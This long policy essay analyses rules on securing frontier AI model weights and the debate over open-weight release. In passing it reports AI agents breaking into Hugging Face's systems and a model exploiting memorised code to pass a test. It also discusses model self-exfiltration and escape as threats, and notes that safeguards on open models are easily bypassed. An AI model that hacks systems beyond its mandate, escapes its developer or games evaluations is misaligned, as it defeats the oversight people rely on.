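New York began with a stricter law. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to have a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that followed its own weak protocol could still have broken that law, because a court might have found the protections unreasonable. California's SB 1047 would have imposed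 a similar duty, but the state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

On 27 March 2026, the governor signed changes she had already negotiated with lawmakers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with California's clause. New York's version is slightly more demanding because the developer must describe its practices "in detail". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

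The amendment also changed what a developer has to report. Under an earlier New York State Senate text, theft or "escape" of a frontier model's weights counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Now a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. California uses the same test, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

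Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and quietly uses it to look for software flaws. Nobody is hurt at first, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in either state. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would start only once the theft had hurt someone and the developer had reason to believe it had. That is far too late for the national-security camp. It is also late for people worried about misuse, because police and vaccine makers could do more with a warning before an attack than after one.

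The final law also doesn't require a third-party audit, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. Illinois's legislature has since passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a policy bulletin. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more information about thefts without a new law.

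### Europe's "adequate" protection

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to requiring a result. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims without creating duties, mention model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases.

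Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This is close to RAND's SL3. A company has to plan for state attackers only if it expects them, although a frontier developer would struggle to claim that it doesn't.

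The Code's measures cover more threats than the American state laws do. They include background checks on people who could reach the weights, barriers to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, and checks for tampering with the training data. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

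That exemption makes sense if the worry is misuse, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It also means that if another company releases an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones, many older closed models lose their protection under the Code.

The EU's AI Office enforces the duty. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The word "adequate" weakens the duty, because a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether SL3 is adequate for a model that a state wants to steal.

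### An order and an accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it doesn't mention model weights or require developers to protect them. It directs agencies to design a voluntary programme through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

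The order attaches security conditions to that access, including protection against insiders. These conditions protect a developer's model from leaks on the government's side, but not from weak security at the developer. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* advises developers to check, before sharing anything, whether the government will protect model weights adequately.

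Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes the unpublished programme, which would reportedly keep models in high-security environments for the 30 days, log access in detail and limit access by the developer's own employees. These requirements are stricter than anything in the state laws. But they would apply only to models that companies chose to submit, and a thief could steal the weights before or after the 30 days.

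The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* doesn't mention weight theft. The companies promise controls to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That would cover a model that broke through the company's defences to copy itself, but not an engineer who sold the weights to a foreign government.

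Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord is one page long, which may explain some of the omissions.

An earlier set of White House promises did cover weights. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading developers to promise to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Eight more companies then made similar promises, which The Verge reported included safeguards for weights but no penalty for companies that broke their word. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord belonged to one of these two groups, and they probably still support protecting weights from theft. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and its text deals mostly with how models behave.

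### The Pentagon as a customer

Defence contracts are the most promising route to a real weight security requirement in the United States. Section 1513 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the framework covers model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a system. It therefore also covers algorithmic insights, which the state clauses on weights leave out. For highly capable systems, the requirements must match those for national security systems.

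Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each new requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Congress left the Pentagon to settle this trade-off, which also determines whether strong security preserves a lead. The law sets no deadline for the framework itself. The certification programme the framework will build on began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finish, so AI developers may wait years.

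A newer bill would give the Pentagon information more quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to:

- tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights
- report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it
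- report serious flaws or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

The bill would require a company to report a theft even if nobody was injured. That would close the largest gap in the state laws, although only the Pentagon would receive the reports. The bill relies on reporting rules and voluntary guidance, so it wouldn't force a company with poor security to improve, though the Pentagon could still refuse to renew the company's contract.

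Contract rules also leave out companies that don't sell to the government, so a thief who can choose a target would look for a developer the rules don't cover. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over military uses of its models.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have made developers describe their "security procedures" in a public framework, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). They later split it up, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which still had no hearing date when Saxena (2026) wrote *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in September. The package would also override, for three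 years, state laws on how developers build models, which Trahan's office said included the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it passes, whatever Congress enacts would replace the state clauses on weights.

### What companies promise

The state laws require companies to follow their published frameworks, so the content of those frameworks now matters more. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic says it meets is much weaker. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's coverage of insiders in the same month that it first released a model under that standard.

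The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability. It lists types of control, such as access management and independent review, but doesn't tie them to a level on RAND's scale. It also lets OpenAI adjust the requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

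Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels. The February 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind reserves its strongest protection for the kind of model Aschenbrenner worried about, while Anthropic first adopted its stronger standard because of concerns about weapons. DeepMind's SL2 is one level too low for models that could help novices build weapons.

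DeepMind also warns that security at one company does much less good if the others don't match it. That is true, but it gives every company an excuse to wait for the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge their risk by comparison with competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many of them from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. For measures to reduce risk, which include protection against theft and self-exfiltration, the median was 21 percent. These scores reflect what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.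 The 30-day rule in the state laws should at least make such changes easier to notice.

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Attackers named | Stated purpose | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Describe and follow the company's own practices for "unreleased" weights | "Internal or external parties" | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Yes | State attorney general |
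| RAISE Act, New York | The same, described "in detail" | The same | The same | From 1 January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate" protection; signatories also set a security goal | Insiders, non-state outsiders, others the company expects | Limiting systemic risk | The Act is; the Code is voluntary | EU AI Office |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing for weights the developer holds | "Adversaries" | Innovation and national security | Not on developers | Federal agencies |
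| White House accord | Nothing | None | Models that behave as intended | No | An auditor for each company |
| Section 1513, defence law | Rules the Pentagon has to write | Cyber attackers, including through suppliers | Securing the AI that the Pentagon acquires | Once contracts include the rules | Pentagon |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Report who has access, and any theft | Insiders and others without authorisation | Protecting Pentagon systems and missions | Not yet law | Pentagon |
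| Anthropic | ASL-3 for its own models; SL4 as advice to the industry | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Preventing catastrophic harm | Through state law | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI (2025) | Stronger controls at "High" capability | No RAND level | Preventing severe harm | Through state law | Mainly OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 to SL4 recommended, depending on capability | Those in RAND's levels | Preventing severe harm | Through state law, where it makes commitments | Mainly Google |

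### Who backed the rules, and why

The state laws and the defence rules have different purposes. New York defines catastrophic risk by harms such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, a cyberattack that an AI carries out without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The misuse and misalignment camps fear these harms. The list doesn't include losing a lead to China, and the law explicitly excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. The defence rules treat AI as a valuable asset that an enemy wants to take.

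The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists the bill's sources as Economic Security California Action and two groups that campaign for AI safety, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, and trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association criticised it. These positions don't show what any of them thought about protecting weights, because the bill also required incident reports, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing platform for researchers. A group could support the bill for the computing platform alone, or oppose it because it dislikes state rules in general.

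In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that California's law was too weak and praised New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York dropped that requirement a few months later, and the amended law lets companies write their own security standards instead of holding them to an outside one. The amendment also changed many other parts of the law, so it doesn't prove that anyone objected to the security duty itself.

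Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have talked mainly about audits. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for including it and didn't mention weight security. Representative Sam Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, but he didn't list protection against theft.

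Some people wanted Congress to do more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the original draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model inside a company's network would also help keep its weights there, but Subramanyam was responding to misbehaving agents, not spies.

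The disagreement over the June order was about how far the government should review new models, and almost everyone involved could still have favoured better protection against theft. A&O Shearman describes months of reported argument inside the administration between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, which ended with the government's access period falling from 90 days to 30. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that some commentators welcomed the order, others feared it would lead to stricter regulation, and others thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

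The Banks–Gillibrand bill is the best example of people supporting the same proposal on model weights for different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the bill would help "maintain America's critical AI advantage". Gillibrand was worried that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill addresses both concerns because it would require companies to report thefts and unprompted actions by their models. But two senators are a small coalition, and they agreed on reporting problems to the Pentagon, which is easier than preventing them.

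xAI is a rare example of a company that separated security from the rest of a rule. It signed only the EU Code's chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act, so its refusal is poor evidence that it opposes protecting weights. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full Code, but they might still oppose a stricter standard.

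### What surveys add

Surveys can measure support for security requirements separately, unlike votes on whole laws. The best-known one is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which Schuett and colleagues published in 2023. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. The respondents rated 50 statements about what developers of advanced AI should do, and on average they agreed with every one. One statement was that a company's information security should grow with the capability of its models until it matched or exceeded that of intelligence agencies, which is about as demanding as SL5.

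Agreement was strongest on other measures, such as risk assessments before release, outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, which 98 percent of respondents supported. Some respondents may have disagreed even where the average showed support, and 41 of the people invited didn't answer. The survey came out before RAND estimated what protection against states would involve, and agreeing with a statement didn't commit respondents to anything. A researcher who favours intelligence-agency security in principle might reconsider after learning how much it would slow research.

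In the 2026 study by Gekker and colleagues, experts had the harder task of ranking security measures against one another, and they placed hardware that guards the weights well below deterrence and permissions for AI agents. But the study was even smaller, and most of its experts presumably already cared about AI security. Schuett and colleagues asked what developers should do but not why. So neither survey can show whether people who fear China and people who fear misaligned AI would accept the same trade-offs.

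## Does the agreement hold when security rules restrict open release?

The camps could split when a developer wants to give its weights away. A rule against theft still lets the developer publish them, because the rule covers copying without permission and publishing gives everyone permission. California's law works this way because it covers only "unreleased" weights, and so does the EU Code, whose duty ends at publication.

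The camps want weights protected mainly because they expect harm if the wrong people get a copy, and those people can download a published model without stealing anything. If a model is dangerous enough that its theft must be prevented, releasing it openly seems unsafe too. Someone who objects to theft because weights are property can still support open release, just as a novelist can object to piracy and still hand out free copies.

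### The consistency argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A stolen model is dangerous because the thief can run it without the developer's safeguards or supervision.
2. Anyone who downloads a published model can do the same.
3. Publishing a dangerous model therefore does at least as much harm as its theft.
4. So anyone who wants the law to prevent the theft should also want it to prevent the publication.

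Step 3 is open to doubt because a secret theft could do more harm than publication, even though publication creates far more copies. Thieves usually keep a stolen model to themselves, so their targets can't use it for defense. If the model is published, a hospital's security staff can use the same model as the gang trying to break in.

Step 4 leaves out the cost of each rule. Suppose better security costs $20 million and lowers the chance of theft by 40 percentage points. It is worth buying if a theft would do more than $50 million of harm. If publishing the same model would bring the public $500 million in benefits, a ban on publishing makes sense only if publication would do more than $500 million of harm. If the model would do $200 million of harm whether stolen or published, a government can consistently require the developer to protect the weights while they are closed and still allow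 their publication. This argument fails for the most dangerous models. If the harm could be a pandemic, no plausible benefit outweighs it, so someone who supports the security requirement should also support the ban.

Defenders of open release often appeal to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If a comparable model is already openly available, publishing another adds little risk. But stealing that second model would add just as little, so marginal risk gives no reason to treat theft and publication differently. Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new open model is 5 percent more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, but after 20 releases the danger is more than two and a half times what it was.

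Open release has considerable benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several. People can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Users can lose access to closed models suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries without their own frontier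 developer, although they think this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

A ban on publishing would also leave the best models with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. People who fear this concentration of power may also dislike strict theft rules, because large companies can pay for guarded buildings and vetted staff much more easily than small ones. Exempting published weights helps, but it gives small developers that can't afford SL3 a reason to put their weights online, which is the outcome the misuse camp most wanted to avoid.

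### Three attempts at a rule

Since 2024, American officials and lawmakers have dealt with the tension by postponing the decision, restricting dangerous releases, or exempting publication altogether.

President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for advice on open weights. In its July 2024 report, the agency judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict some releases later if the evidence called for it.

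This was a sensible answer for the models of 2024, but a government that waits for evidence about a published model can't withdraw the model once the evidence arrives. This is less of a problem because open models lag behind closed ones, so officials can test the best closed models to get some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do.

California's SB 1047 came much closer to the consistency argument. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft and withhold from the public any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon.

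The dispute over open release first centred on a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. An open developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines, so the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. Further training was a harder problem. The original developer would have remained responsible for versions that other people trained further, unless they spent more than $10 million doing so, in which case they would have become responsible. A closed developer could have cited its monitoring as a reason to think its model was safe enough, but an open developer would have had to show that its model was safe enough even after strangers had retrained it. No known method of training a model to refuse harmful requests reliably survives retraining, so the open developer would have had to show that the model lacked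 the dangerous ability altogether.

California's SB 1047 allowed for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a number of AI researchers still opposed the bill, partly because of how it would affect open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so his veto didn't settle the question of open release. Lawmakers avoided that question the next year by leaving any ban on dangerous releases out of SB 53.

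The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, distinguished most sharply between theft and publication. It required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Published weights needed no licence. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one customer in India, but not to post the same weights online for anyone in India or China to download.

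The Commerce Department left open models out of the rule because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. This applies the idea of marginal risk consistently, by loosening controls on closed weights whenever a free substitute appears.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted the countries placed in a lower tier. Most of the argument had been about limits on chip exports, so the decision to rescind the rule is little evidence of what anyone thought about controlling weights.

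### The quarrel over Kimi K3

China's Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. The model approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

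On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). An early copy has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The number later passed 70, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend.

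The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open models carry "real and distinct" risks, because nobody can take published weights back and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models are dangerous too, because attackers can break into them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

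This argument uses weak weight security as a reason for openness, and it is only partly convincing. Keeping a model closed is worth less if a thief may take it anyway, but a 30 percent chance that one state gets a copy is still very different from a certainty that everyone gets one.

Amodei replied three days later in a post that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse a model are not usually legitimate American businesses. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. Such a government could train its best model in secret and never publish it. Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale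 distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios reports that the White House AI adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect that business. Nvidia sells chips and Dell sells servers to people who want to run models themselves.

Neither side asked for weaker protection of closed weights. OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour of open models but keep the weights of their best models secret. These positions are consistent if the companies support a developer's right to choose whether to publish its weights. A weight security requirement could therefore keep the support of most signatories if it did not restrict publishing, but would probably lose the support of many if it did.

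Amodei's compulsory tests come close to restricting open release. He doesn't say in the post what should happen to an open model that fails, but the tests would have little effect if failing them couldn't stop a release. If regulators also required safeguards to survive further training, every model with a dangerous ability would fail, given how easily researchers have removed refusals. His position is therefore compatible with the consistency argument, because he opposes a ban on open models as a category but his tests could rule out particular ones. He mentions research on training methods that might make open release safer, which would narrow the conflict if they worked.

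### Does openness help defenders?

The letter's strongest claim about security is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face faced this need the same month, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents and had to take apart the tools they had used. CBS News reports that closed models such as Claude Opus refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models. One of them was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

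This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders during an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing frontier models, because GLM-5.2 was useful despite being well behind the best closed models at hacking. A closed developer could also approve defenders in advance and switch off the safeguards for them, although a small company that has never needed such approval may not have it when it is attacked.

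Z.ai argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed developers shouldn't control who gets them. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face adds that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos, head of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A hospital may have old equipment, few technical staff and machines it can't turn off. A free model may show the hospital where its weaknesses are but give it no way to fix them quickly.

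*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of this difference in speed. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so outsiders can see a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. The researchers had GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, study such fixes, and it produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The total of about $6,000 would be within the means of a single professional hacker on RAND's scale. Attackers could therefore exploit flaws that defenders had already repaired, before the repairs reached users.

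In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and offered it only to selected defenders to give them a head start. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These Anthropic researchers think GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, has since given attackers similar abilities without meaningful safeguards, though they accept that defenders can use it too. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers have also found that safeguards on other open models are easy to remove.

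Even Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and let selected security partners use it first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that supporters and critics of open release could both cite this in their favour. Z.ai had accepted that the timing of publication affects safety, but two weeks is long enough only to fix a few urgent flaws, not to deliver the fixes to every hospital.

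The effect of openness probably depends on the type of attack. A company can fix software on millions of machines in days or weeks. Amodei fears that biology is different, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years even if it goes well. The letter's signatories have no comparable answer for biology, where free access to the attacker's model wouldn't give the public a vaccine.

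### How far behind are the open models?

If open models soon catch up with closed ones, stealing a closed model gives the thief its abilities only a little earlier than waiting would. Most estimates put open models four to seven months behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models lag behind. The research institute put the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure, 4.4 months, from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models and based the figure on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

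AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

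UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. In a simulated break-in at a company, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. No one was defending the simulated network, so the test shows only an ability to attack small, poorly protected companies.

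The two institutes also asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The results are preliminary, and the institutes didn't convert them into a gap in months.

A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader set of hacking tests.

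The jump was quick because Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 instead of training a new one. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during further training. A regulator who tested GLM-5.2 in June and judged it acceptable would have learned little about what the same base model could do by August.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on an online forum, compares public and private tests and concludes that the lag is almost twice as long as the public ones show. Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 also benefited from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports a test in which the model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source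 code. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that the security company Irregular examined. But Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory may not change the comparison between open and closed models much.

### What a theft would gain

The number of months for which a thief has something that others can't download is easy to estimate. Call the lag L, the time of the theft t, counted in months from the closed model's release, and the time needed to get the stolen copy running s. The thief then has exclusive use, apart from the developer and its customers, for

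L − t − s months,

or none if the result is negative. If he steals the model before its release, t is negative and he gains more time. The table assumes that he needs one month to get the copy running.

| Time of theft | Exclusive use if open models are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 months |
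| Three months after release | 0 months | 3 months |
| Six months after release | 0 months | 0 months |

If the forum essay is right that a measured lag of four months is closer to eight, someone who stole a model on the day of its release would have about seven months before free models caught up. But at the measured lags, strong protection achieves very little for a model that has been on sale for half a year. A requirement could reasonably focus on new or unreleased models and relax as free ones catch up. The EU Code and the Diffusion Rule both allowed for this.

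The calculation treats theft as a single event. A spy who stays inside the developer's network can take each new model as it appears and remain ahead of the free models as long as nobody finds him. Finding and removing intruders may therefore be worth more than the table suggests.

It also assumes that an open model is as useful to an attacker as a stolen one with the same scores. In some respects the open one is more useful, because other people have already written the software to run it and published versions that don't refuse requests. Its usefulness also depends on its size. Most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it, because its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. GLM-5.3 is smaller, with 320 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit on two of Nvidia's B300 chips. Those would cost $10 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier, so a hacker with $10,000 could run the model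 for about six weeks, compared with three and a half days for a stolen four-terabyte model.

### Which reasons survive

For people worried about cyberattacks, protection against theft still gives defenders a few months with the best models before most criminals get them. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest that those months can be very useful. AISI, too, describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If a thief had taken Mythos Preview in April, defenders would have lost most of that time.

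A delay of a few months helps much less against biological weapons. If defences take years to develop, it makes little difference whether criminals get a dangerous ability through theft or a few months later through a free download. Someone who wants weights guarded because of biological weapons has to accept the consistency argument and support some limit on publishing, or hope that filtering training data keeps the ability out of open models. The lag in biology may differ from the four to seven months found for hacking, since AISI warns against applying the results of its hacking tests to other abilities.

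The national-security camp still has a reason to support protection, but a theft is worth less to China than it would be if open models were far behind. China can download the best open model, and its own developers may have better ones that they haven't published. Stealing a model on release day therefore gains it at most the time open models take to catch up, which is four to seven months on most measures. The expensive upgrade in the earlier worked example breaks even at a 36 percent chance of theft if seven months are at stake, and at 55 percent if only four are. Cheap protection is still easy to justify, but isolating all research from the internet becomes harder to defend on national-security grounds alone. The exception is Aschenbrenner's case of a secret model that speeds up AI research, because a thief might do a great deal with it in six months and no free substitute would exist.

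Those who want to keep model weights from China also have to decide whether to support American open models. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to China without theft. But the Trump administration encouraged open models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, hoping that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. A government can support both security and open release if it wants good models published and the very best ones kept secret, which is roughly what OpenAI and Google already do.

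For people worried about misalignment, open models limit how long a careful developer's pause protects the public, just as a close competitor does. If an open model will have the same dangerous ability in four months, a year-long pause gives about four months of protection. An international agreement that depends on knowing where every copy runs can't cover open models, but it could still cover closed models that are more capable than any open one.

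Their concern about self-exfiltration is less affected, because a model that escapes from its developer may have passwords or knowledge of the company's systems that no downloaded model has, and it acts without an owner who could switch it off. Protection against tampering matters even to a developer that plans to publish the weights. If someone secretly alters them the day before release, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version.

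## Does the agreement hold when security is presented as a way to win a race?

People who want to win a race and people who want to slow it down would use a protected lead in opposite ways. Strong security also delays the developer, which only some of them see as a drawback.

Suppose an American developer will finish a dangerous new model in month 12, and a Chinese rival will finish a comparable one in month 18. A thief who copies the American model on the day it is ready needs one month to get it running.

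| Case | Leader has the model | Rival has it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft and no extra security | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Theft | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Security prevents theft but slows the leader by two months | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 months |
| Security prevents theft and slows both sides by two months | Month 14 | Month 20 | 6 months |

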